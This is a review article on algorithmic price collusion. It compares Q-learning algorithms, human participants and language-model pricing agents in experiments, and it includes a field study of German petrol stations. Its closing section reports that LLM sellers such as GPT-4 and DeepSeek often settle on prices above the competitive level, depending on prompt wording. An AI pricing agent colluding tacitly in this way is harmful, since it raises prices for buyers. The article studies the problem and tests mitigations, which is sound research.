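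The algorithms also had an advantage because each faced only the rival it had trained with, while people met someone new in every supergame. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the sellers in such simulations use the same algorithm, settings and available prices, and start at the same moment. They think real firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate these choices. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a new market.

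This objection is weaker for Werner's best duopoly algorithms. They all learned the same rule, so any two of them should be able to collude even if they were not trained together. But only 19% of runs at the selected settings produced that rule. If two firms each picked a run at random, both would have it less than 4% of the time. Other pairings might also keep prices high, but simulations of algorithms with their original training partners do not show whether they would.

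### People cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues, including Werner, found the opposite ranking when they compared people and Q-learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. The researchers combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four continuation probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95. They ran new human sessions for combinations that earlier experiments had not covered.

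Q-learning algorithms with settings taken from Calvano and colleagues cooperated less than people in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly less in eight. When cooperation was least attractive, people still cooperated occasionally, while the algorithms never did. Algorithms that explored more also cooperated more. They cooperated more than people when both the reward and the continuation probability were very high, but still less than people at low and intermediate values.

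Relative to the gain from cooperating, the temptation to defect is the same in both games, so it does not explain why the ranking differs from that in Werner's duopolies. In the sixty-buyer game, a seller who undercuts a price of 4 gains 60, which is two-thirds of the 90 difference in profit between both sellers charging 4 and both charging 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with a reward of 40, defecting gains 10, which is also two-thirds of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

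However, a seller who cooperates alone loses less in the pricing game. Compared with a common price of 1, a seller who charges 4 alone loses 30, or a third of the 90. A lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma loses 13 out of 15. This fits the finding that Q-learning does especially badly where cooperation is risky. The selected duopoly setting also had the longest exploration that Werner tried. Algorithms that fail to reach 4 can still settle on 2 or 3, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has no option between cooperation and defection. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

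In the prisoner's dilemma, an algorithm's strategy also depends on whether it trains with one partner or several. With a fixed partner, the algorithms learned tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a new strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players with the new strategy alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. When the researchers rematched algorithms within larger groups, the new strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. Algorithms' strategies may therefore differ from people's partly because most simulated algorithms train with a single partner.

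### Different outcomes behind the same average

Algorithms with identical settings can end up behaving very differently. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), Siegieda sorted 1,000 simulated duopolies by their final prices. The simulations used Klein's market, in which two sellers take turns choosing from seven prices between 0 and 1. The monopoly price is 1/2, and the competitive benchmark gives each seller a profit of 0.061.

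| Final behaviour | Share of runs | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/2 | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | 0.094 |

The average profit was 0.109, or 75% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, but only a quarter of the pairs reached the monopoly price. In nearly a third of the runs, prices repeatedly fell and jumped back up, much like the Edgeworth cycles in Fonseca and Normann's human experiments.

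The same caution applies to some of Werner's figures. The three-seller average of 2.26 could combine many kinds of behaviour, though an average of 3.975 allows little variation.

Siegieda also paired algorithms with different memories. When one seller could not respond to past prices, the cycles disappeared, but 74% of pairs settled at a price of 1/6, where profits were barely above the competitive level. When one seller's memory covered two periods instead of one, 51% of pairs reached the monopoly price. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. Prices did become more stable in both cases, but much lower in the first.

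### Collusion or failed learning

The algorithms may charge high prices because they have learned to punish undercutting, or because they stopped learning before they discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues took the second possibility seriously because of a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers set quantities. Sellers without memory restricted their output even more than sellers with memory, although they could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues used the forced price cut to show that their own algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

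Den Boer and colleagues dispute that inference. They simplified the logit market to two prices and found that many high-price outcomes did not come from collusive strategies. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even a forced price increase set off this pattern.

Others attribute apparent collusion to the way the algorithms learn. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms trading a storable good, such as electricity kept in batteries. They suggest that too little exploration may lead to outcomes that only look collusive. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed what the algorithms learn from each round. An ordinary Q-learning seller that ties at 4 in the sixty-buyer game learns only that it earned 120. In their version, it would also learn that a price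 of 3 would have earned 180. With this extra information, prices became competitive.

Werner's duopolies are fairly strong evidence against the idea that too little exploration fully explains the algorithms' high prices. The setting with the longest exploration produced an average price of 3.975, well above the average of 3.51 across all settings. The 100 best algorithms also learned a rule that is an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.95, so neither seller could gain by abandoning it. It is therefore reasonable to call the high price these algorithms charged collusion.

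The case is weaker for ordinary runs. In the earlier version of the study, Werner reports that under most settings, many pairs did not end up responding optimally to each other. The suggested reason is that in this market small price changes cause large jumps in profit, which makes learning harder. Where algorithms in three-seller markets kept prices above 1 without any punishment, failed learning is the more natural explanation.

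Many human pairs might not pass such a strict test either. Bruttel's participants punished less severely than the benchmark equilibrium required, and most participants in the long Cournot experiment by Friedman and colleagues did not know the best response to the Nash quantity. Experimenters still describe high human prices as tacit collusion. By the same loose definition, Werner's algorithm pairs colluded more than people did. A stricter comparison is difficult because a researcher can restart two trained algorithms from the same state and force one to deviate, but cannot do this with two people.

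Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that firms would use Q-learning, because it earned less than the first alternative pricing rule they tried. In *Artificial Collusion*, they advise competition authorities to focus for now on software that carries out a cartel agreement or that programmers designed to collude. Calvano and colleagues likewise expected firms to drop algorithms that perform badly, but they considered their own algorithms close enough to optimal to be a concern.

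## Markets that mix people and algorithms

Replacing one of two human sellers with a trained algorithm hardly changes the price. Werner had 32 people play the sixty-buyer game against the best duopoly algorithm from the simulations, which follows win-stay lose-shift. The algorithm no longer learned during the experiment and opened every supergame at a price of 4. Participants knew which seller was an algorithm but not what rule it followed. Its profit went to another participant who made no decisions, so undercutting it still took money from a person.

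The table shows average market prices over all three supergames, with the algorithm-only prices from the simulations for comparison.

| Sellers using an algorithm | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.975 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the difference between 2.48 and 2.61 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.84), but prices were significantly higher when both sellers were algorithms than when one was a person. With three sellers, having one algorithm in the market seems to have lowered the price, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). Having a second algorithm raised it again.

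### Why the algorithm's rule fails with many people

Markets differed widely, which the averages don't show. Werner estimated which strategies people used against the algorithm in the last supergame of the duopolies. The profits and prices in this table follow from the algorithm's rule if the person makes no mistakes.

| Person's strategy | Estimated share of people | Person's profit per round | Algorithm's profit per round | Average market price |
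|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 120 | 120 | 4 |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 29% | 105 | 15 | 2 |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 45 | 15 | 1 |

People who alternate charge 3 to undercut the algorithm's price of 4, match its price of 1 in the punishment round, and undercut it again when it returns to 4. With a 95% continuation probability, they earn an expected total of about 2,140 over a supergame. The punishment makes this 11% less than the 2,400 they would earn from steady cooperation. That loss is small, and the person still earns seven times as much as the algorithm.

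If people had followed these strategies perfectly, the average price in the last supergame would have been about 3.1. But the estimates imply that about 8% of choices departed from the strategy, and the overall average of 2.61 also includes the earlier supergames, when people were still learning.

The rule is also poorly suited to the way people usually build cooperation. Experienced human pairs reach an average price of about 3, but the algorithm punishes a shared price of 3 as a deviation. Someone who tries to restore cooperation by going straight back to 4, instead of first matching the algorithm's price of 1, sells nothing, and the algorithm stays at 1. In Bruttel's experiment, some people deliberately charged high prices to persuade a rival to cooperate, but doing so against win-stay lose-shift prolongs the punishment.

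Two algorithms avoid these problems because each responds exactly as the other's rule requires, whereas a person has to work out the algorithm's rule from a few dozen rounds of prices.

### Adding a third seller

When two people face one algorithm, they have to solve the same problem together. After a deviation, all three sellers must charge 1 in the same round, and then both people must raise their prices to 4 along with the algorithm. Werner found that some groups colluded at 4, but most failed to coordinate and stayed near 1.

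When two of the three sellers are algorithms, only one person has to work out the algorithms' rule. The algorithms punish undercutting for only one round, which is too short to deter it with three sellers, so a person earns more by alternating between prices of 3 and 1 than by cooperating. Yet an estimated 48% of people cooperated, 29% alternated and 22% always charged 1. Many people evidently didn't find the most profitable strategy, or didn't want to use it.

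Werner also paired people with two algorithms that punished for longer than win-stay lose-shift and that nobody could profitably exploit. Prices were lower in every supergame than with win-stay lose-shift, possibly because the more complicated strategies were harder to understand. In theory, these algorithms should have supported higher prices. A strategy's strength against a perfectly rational rival is therefore a poor guide to how it performs with people.

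### A tit-for-tat algorithm that raised prices

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that a single algorithm could increase collusion among three sellers. Their market had 24 buyers, and the sellers could charge only 100 or 60. Each earned 800 if all three charged 100 and 480 if all charged 60, while a seller who undercut the other two earned 1,440. With only two prices, the game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma presented as a market.

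The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat. It charged the high price in the first round. After that, it charged the high price with a probability equal to the share of rivals who had done so in the previous round. For example, if one of the two rivals had charged 100, the algorithm did so half of the time. As in Werner's experiment, its profit went to an inactive participant.

The experiment had 309 participants. Some knew whether their market included an algorithm, while others knew only that the chance was 50%. The table shows how often sellers charged the high price in rounds 6 to 19 of the third and last supergame.

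| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an algorithm was present | 28% | 38% |
| Only that there was a 50% chance | 22% | 51% |

In the two information conditions combined, the algorithm significantly increased high pricing in the second and third supergames. The effect was also significant among participants who were unsure whether the algorithm was present, but not among those who knew it was. Knowing had no significant effect by itself, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that people respond less favourably to an algorithm they know about.

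Participants associated algorithms with competition. At the end, those who had been uncertain whether their market included an algorithm estimated how likely it was that it did. The average estimate was 58% in all-human markets and 46% in markets with an algorithm. People who had experienced more failed attempts at coordination were more likely to suspect an algorithm.

The algorithm's owner earned significantly less than the two human sellers. In half of the cases where one rival undercut, the algorithm still charged 100 and sold nothing. Its cooperative pricing benefited the whole market at its owner's expense, so every firm would prefer a competitor to adopt such an algorithm first.

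That willingness may also explain why tit-for-tat succeeded where win-stay lose-shift failed. When only one of their two rivals had charged the high price, people who had charged the low price switched to the high one only 10% of the time. Tit-for-tat switched half of the time, which gave the rival charging the high price some support. Win-stay lose-shift would have kept the low price. But Normann and Sternberg's sellers also had only two prices to coordinate on, and neither experiment tested both rules in the same market.

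### Letting people decide whether to delegate

Real firms choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Normann and colleagues had 100 participants in their baseline and another 200 who could use Werner's win-stay lose-shift algorithm. Half of the 200 could let it set all their prices for a whole supergame. The other half could ask it for price recommendations and override them in any round. All 200 decided whether to use it at the start of each of the five supergames.

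Before choosing, participants saw average profits per supergame from Werner's experiment.

| Own choice | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| Use the algorithm | 2,120 | 1,190 |
| Set own prices | 1,577 | 1,313 |

A participant who uses the algorithm gains an average of 543 if the rival also uses it and loses an average of 123 if the rival does not. Based on these averages, using the algorithm is worthwhile if there is at least an 18% chance that the rival will use it. Most participants used the algorithm at first, but fewer did so over time.

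| | Own pricing only | Full delegation | Overridable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, first supergame | – | 70% | 86% |
| Adoption, fifth supergame | – | 47% | 77% |
| Market price, first supergame | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Market price, fifth supergame | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Adoption of the algorithm ranged from 45% to 86% across all supergames and was higher when people could override it. Full delegation raised prices at first, but by the fifth supergame prices were 0.40 below the baseline, and with overridable advice they were 0.90 below it.

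The second difference is well established. The first is less certain because it is significant in a regression but not in a simpler test comparing matching-group averages (p = 0.11). Either way, access to an algorithm that colludes perfectly when playing against itself did not make experienced people more collusive.

### Failure to adopt together

With full delegation, the price depended on how many sellers in a pair had delegated. The profits that Normann and colleagues report imply these average market prices:

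| Sellers who delegated | First supergame | Fifth supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Neither | 1.64 | 1.42 |

With 47% of sellers delegating and random pairing, both sellers would delegate in about 22% of pairs, one in 50% and neither in 28%. Weighting the average price in each type of pair by these shares gives 2.72, which matches the observed average. Most of the shortfall from the baseline price of 3.12 therefore comes from pairs in which neither seller delegated. Mixed pairs contribute less, and pairs in which both delegated partly offset the shortfall.

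The low prices in pairs without an algorithm are surprising, because these people played the same game as the baseline group. One possible reason is that people who decline to delegate are also less cooperative. The price gap already existed in the first supergame, although the number of observations implies that only four pairs had no algorithm at that point. Normann and colleagues also suggest that people undercut early to test whether their rival was using the algorithm, which could spoil cooperation between two humans. Earlier experience of undercutting may also have made participants more competitive.

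In 44 of 127 mixed markets (35%), the person took advantage of the algorithm by alternating between undercutting it and joining its punishment. Only 27% of those who set their own prices cooperated consistently. The algorithm's owner earned an average of 21 a round against someone who alternated, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. These low earnings may explain why some people stopped delegating.

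Normann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a desire to beat the rival. Participants had practised against the algorithm and had seen evidence that cooperation was profitable, so misunderstanding seems unlikely. But Normann and colleagues also cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people deviated too often against a robot whose strategy they knew. That design removed concern for another person's earnings, so spite cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may find the immediate gain from undercutting hard to resist.

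### Overriding the algorithm's advice

The ability to override the algorithm made people more willing to adopt it but less likely to collude. Even when both sellers had asked for advice, their profits in the fifth supergame imply an average price of 2.2, whereas two sellers who always followed the advice would have charged 4.

When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, participants followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the supergame. Those who ignored the recommendation charged an average of 2.2 less than 4. The algorithm then advised both sellers to charge 1, but participants overrode that advice between 32% and 43% of the time, usually by charging more, which extended the punishment.

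The recommended punishment lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 rounds when only one seller had the algorithm. In one market, the first punishment lasted 21 rounds. Even after the first punishment ended, participants followed the new recommendation to charge 4 only 37% of the time.

The advice may therefore have been worse than no advice. Two people who both charge 3 earn 90 each and might continue to do so, but the algorithm recommends that they drop to 1. If only one follows the advice, that seller takes the whole market and the other has a new reason for distrust. Normann and colleagues suggest that people accept the algorithm in general but lose confidence in particular recommendations that seem costly.

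Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, also studied recommendations that sellers could ignore. They designed two algorithms that recommended collusive strategies in a repeated Bertrand game. Following the first algorithm's advice is an equilibrium, but they show that following the second's, which recommends a softer punishment, is not.

Hunold and Werner report that sellers took the recommendations into account when setting prices, but that the softer algorithm lowered market prices. Advice meant to promote collusion can therefore make a market more competitive if the punishment is too weak. The win-stay lose-shift advice had a similar effect even though following it was an equilibrium, so a strong enough punishment does not prevent this by itself.

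### Evidence from German petrol stations

In the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in Werner's duopolies. They examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

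Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, explain the method in a 2023 summary with the same title. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

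Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, assuming that headquarters helped with the cost. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all stations had adopted than when none had.

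In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in duopolies rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and did not change when only one did. Their 2020 working paper put the increase at 28%, so the estimate is sensitive to the method, but both versions show the same pattern.

Werner's prices follow this pattern closely: 2.48 with no algorithms, 2.61 with one and 3.975 with two. A possible explanation from the experiment is that an algorithm can sustain a high price only if its rival responds in the right way, and many people do not. The experiment also suggests that an unchanged average price could hide a transfer between sellers. In Werner's mixed duopolies, the market price was almost the same as with two people, but the person earned about a third more than the algorithm's owner.

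Werner's trained algorithms charge 4 from the first round, while petrol margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. The mixed-market experiments cannot test this interpretation, because their algorithms had stopped learning.

After both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each also became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, with no comparable change in its response to price increases. This looks more like price matching than win-stay lose-shift.

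Speed could be an important part of the explanation. In the sixty-buyer game, an undercutter keeps the whole market for a full round, whether the rival is a person or an algorithm. A petrol station gains very little from a price cut that its rival matches within minutes. Algorithms had no speed advantage in the laboratory markets, so those experiments may understate the effect of fast software. Assad and colleagues also cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

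The delegation experiment is harder to apply to petrol stations. Its participants were mostly students who decided every few minutes whether to use the algorithm and could drop it after one bad experience. A station may adopt pricing software because its brand supports it, and may keep it for reasons unrelated to collusion, such as saving staff time. The finding that people abandon an algorithm after rivals exploit it may therefore apply more to small independent sellers than to large chains.

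The field study also does not show whether competing stations used the same software. In the experiments, two sellers who delegated always had identical algorithms, which made coordination easy. Different algorithms might have trouble colluding, and a common supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which stations use the same supplier.

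## Language models as price setters

The Q-learning algorithms in the earlier experiments learned to price over a great many rounds in one market. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has already learned from enormous amounts of text to follow written instructions, so a firm can ask it for a price without first training it in that market. In experiments, pairs of language models often settle on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. How far above depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the information it receives.

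### From instructions to a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed a set-up that several later studies reuse. In every round, a computer program sends each seller's model a written prompt, which contains:

- the seller's goal, its cost per unit and a price above which nobody would buy
- the seller's own prices, sales and profits in the last 100 rounds, along with the rival's prices
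- notes on plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round.

The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The program then calculates sales and profits and adds them to the next prompt. The model itself does not change during the game, so the history and the notes are its only memory of the market. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

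Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a language model starts with what it learned about business and competition from its training texts. Human participants also bring general knowledge and read instructions in ordinary words. But they usually know how prices determine profits, whereas the models aren't given the demand formula. The models also get the full instructions again every round, while participants read them once, and only the participants keep their earnings. Differences between 20 runs of one model show how much its answers vary by chance, while differences between 20 human pairs also reflect differences among 40 people.

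### The GPT-4 duopolies

An early simulation in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) produced prices of around 7 in a market with a Nash price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. Fish and colleagues used the logit market from the best-known Q-learning study, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had no competitor.

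The experiment had 21 duopolies of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the models to explore different strategies. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion or price wars, or revealed that the rival was a computer program.

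Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 rounds, about 48% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, prices were significantly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting prompt gave the models no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor typically increases sales, GPT-4 answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials with either prompt. The difference in pricing must come from emphasis or from the encouragement to take risks. When the two sellers in a duopoly had different prompts, both still priced above the Nash level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

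### Concern about price wars

Avoiding price wars may be one reason the models set high prices. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences in the models' notes that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were about avoiding one. About 60% of those 221 came from sellers with the profit prompt. But such sentences were rare among the more than 88,000 in the notes, and a model's stated reasons may not determine its price.

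Fish and colleagues tested whether a seller's written plans affect its price by going back to early rounds of finished games and replacing the plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the distance from the Nash to the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also erased the seller's insights, but this alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Text about avoiding price wars therefore raises prices, but the measured effect is much smaller than the gap between the Nash price and what the models charged.

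The sellers also responded to each other's prices, but only mildly. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other. If both charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, the demand formula with 100 potential buyers implies that it earns an extra 2.8 in that round. The rival's reaction, which fades over the following rounds, costs it only about 1.1 in total. The average reaction was thus too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. A model that predicts a price war may still keep its price high, in which case the rival's mild reaction is never observed.

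### Reruns with other models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which reasons at length before it answers. The average price was 1.79, an index of 70%. Sellers earned 27.2 a round on average, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. Some sellers must therefore have charged very different prices from their rivals, or some pairs must have priced far from the average.

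Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower than with the earlier model. With the profit prompt, the mean price was above the Nash price, as were prices in 76% of runs, but only about 5% of runs exceeded the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the mean price was below the Nash price, so the earlier finding of high prices under both prompts did not carry over to DeepSeek-V3.1.

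In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small DeepSeek model moved to tacit collusion even though the sellers started within 0.05 of the Nash price. Larger versions of the model behaved similarly.

### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair two copies of the same model with the same information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in the same logit market. "Patient" sellers were told to use a discount factor of 0.95, and "short-sighted" sellers a discount factor of 0. A game ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table also includes a smaller test with GPT-5-mini. The table's indices are measured from the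 Nash price.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 price | Index | GPT-5-mini price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 73% | 2.31 | 186% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 32% | 2.00 | 116% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 23% | 2.09 | 136% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −94% |

For DeepSeek-R1, differences in patience or information cut the increase over the Nash price by more than half. Prices were also low when a patient language model faced a trained Q-learning algorithm. They ended at about 1.51 if the algorithm had stopped learning and 1.58 if it hadn't, and neither pairing reached stable prices within 1,000 rounds. A difference in model size mattered little, since a pair with 32 and 14 billion parameters reached 1.78.

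Keppo and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini follows the same pattern, but its prices cast doubt on the word "fragile". Even the mismatched pairs charged more than the monopoly price. Two patient sellers who both charge 2.31 earn about 24 each per 100 potential buyers, little more than at the Nash price, while at 2.00 they would earn about 33. A difference in patience therefore moved the price closer to the most profitable level. GPT-5-mini's short-sighted pairs also priced far below the Nash price, which is a poor choice even for a seller who cares only about the current round. With five runs per condition, the test shows that the instructions matter, but it does not show that the model was playing an equilibrium.

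More sellers also made it harder for DeepSeek-R1 to coordinate, though the published percentages overstate the effect. Keppo and colleagues compare all market sizes with the duopoly Nash price, so a final price of 1.51 with five sellers appears to be only 3% above the competitive level. The demand formula gives a Nash price of about 1.31 and a joint-profit price of about 2.10 for five sellers, which puts the index near 26%. Three sellers averaged 2.00, exactly the joint-profit price for a market of that size.

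### How the model receives and returns information

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that the technical set-up can determine whether prices are high. They studied differentiated products and identical goods. With identical goods, most of the standard learning algorithms they tried ended up pricing close to marginal cost.

Language models kept prices high even in that market when they chose a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. In another set-up, a model received a summary of past results and chose probabilities for a range of prices, and a program used those probabilities to set prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Pairs of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which feature matters most. Asking a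 model for a price every round is expensive, so a firm trying to save money may end up with the more competitive set-up.

When the two sellers had different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Language models also earned more than many standard learning algorithms, which needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle when they played each other. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every other price would have earned.

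Garra tested three ways to lower prices. A warning in the prompt reduced above-Nash pricing but did not eliminate it. The other two changed what a high price earned, and they worked better in these runs. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices under the profit prompt close to the Nash level and left no significant difference between the two prompts. Adding a third seller with random prices had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the Nash benchmark for that market.

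### People and models in the same game

Few studies compare language models with people as price setters. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between language models and people in strategic games, lists the study by Fish and colleagues as having no human participants. In *Bertrand_AI*, Lee (2026) reran a human Bertrand experiment with language models, but that experiment had three sellers who could chat. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paired people with GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no prices, and found that cooperation was initially about as high as between two people.

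In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same duopoly game. Sellers with zero costs competed for one sale per round at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. The competitive price was 2 and the monopoly price 10. Each seller picked a starting price and a rule for changing it after winning or losing the sale, and the rules then set prices for 50 rounds. Each pair stayed together for five of these games and could revise their rules between games.

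The human data come from 966 online participants. One group saw only the controls for building a rule, and a second also saw a warning about price wars. A third could adopt tit-for-tat with one click and was told that both sellers would profit if they used it with a starting price of 10. The models played without a warning or a ready-made rule.

| Who chose the rules | Average market price | Index from 2 |
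|---|---|---|
| People, no guidance | 3.43 | 18% |
| People, warned about price wars | 4.13 | 27% |
| People, offered tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 41% |
| Five model versions, all pairings | 3.55 | 19% |
| Only models with extended reasoning | 5.20 | 40% |

Prices varied widely around the average for all model pairings. Llama 3.3, the oldest model, set lower prices than people who received no guidance. GLM-5 with extended reasoning set the highest prices of any group, human or model. The reasoning models mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price. Only about 8% of people's rules resembled this strategy when the experimenters had not suggested it.

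This is the best available evidence that some language models collude more than people under the same rules. But the figure of 5.20 comes from only 15 pairs, and the models had to justify their choice before submitting it. Choosing a pricing rule in advance may also suit models better than people, because people cannot react when the rule starts to go wrong. The human index of 18% is well below the 30% to 50% typical of first-time rivals who set their own prices each round.

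### Prompts and human instructions

The experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues also shows that concern about price wars can raise human prices. The warning raised the average price by 0.70, just as the price-war sentences raised GPT-4's prices. Part of the increase came from the rules themselves. When Hillenbrand and colleagues matched the warned participants' first rules against those of unwarned participants, the price was still 0.33 higher than between two unwarned sellers. Access to a neutral chatbot had no significant effect on prices, although 74% of the people with access sent it at least one message.

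The two prompts used by Fish and colleagues closely parallel the instructions that Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero-Cosano gave human participants, which stressed either winning the market or the winner's earnings. Like those participants, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 charged less when the wording emphasized sales than when it emphasized profit. Only the direction of this effect is comparable, because the markets, benchmarks and number of rounds differ.

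The effects may also differ in how long they last. Emphasis in the instructions influenced people mainly at the start, while the models' prices still differed between the two prompts after 250 rounds, perhaps because the models received the same wording again in every round. These experiments cannot show whether framing effects would last as long in people if they were reminded before every decision.

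Small changes in a prompt's wording can have unexpected results. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the change, and GPT-4's notes mentioned price wars more often. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a discount factor of zero did lower prices, but that instruction gives future profit no weight at all. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that even wording about efficiency can speed up tacit collusion.

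Direct requests can have a larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. A price of about 1.47 would have been low enough to avoid collusion, so the model cut prices much further than the request implied. Sonntag and Zizzo's quantity setters also complied with a request, in their case to restrict output.
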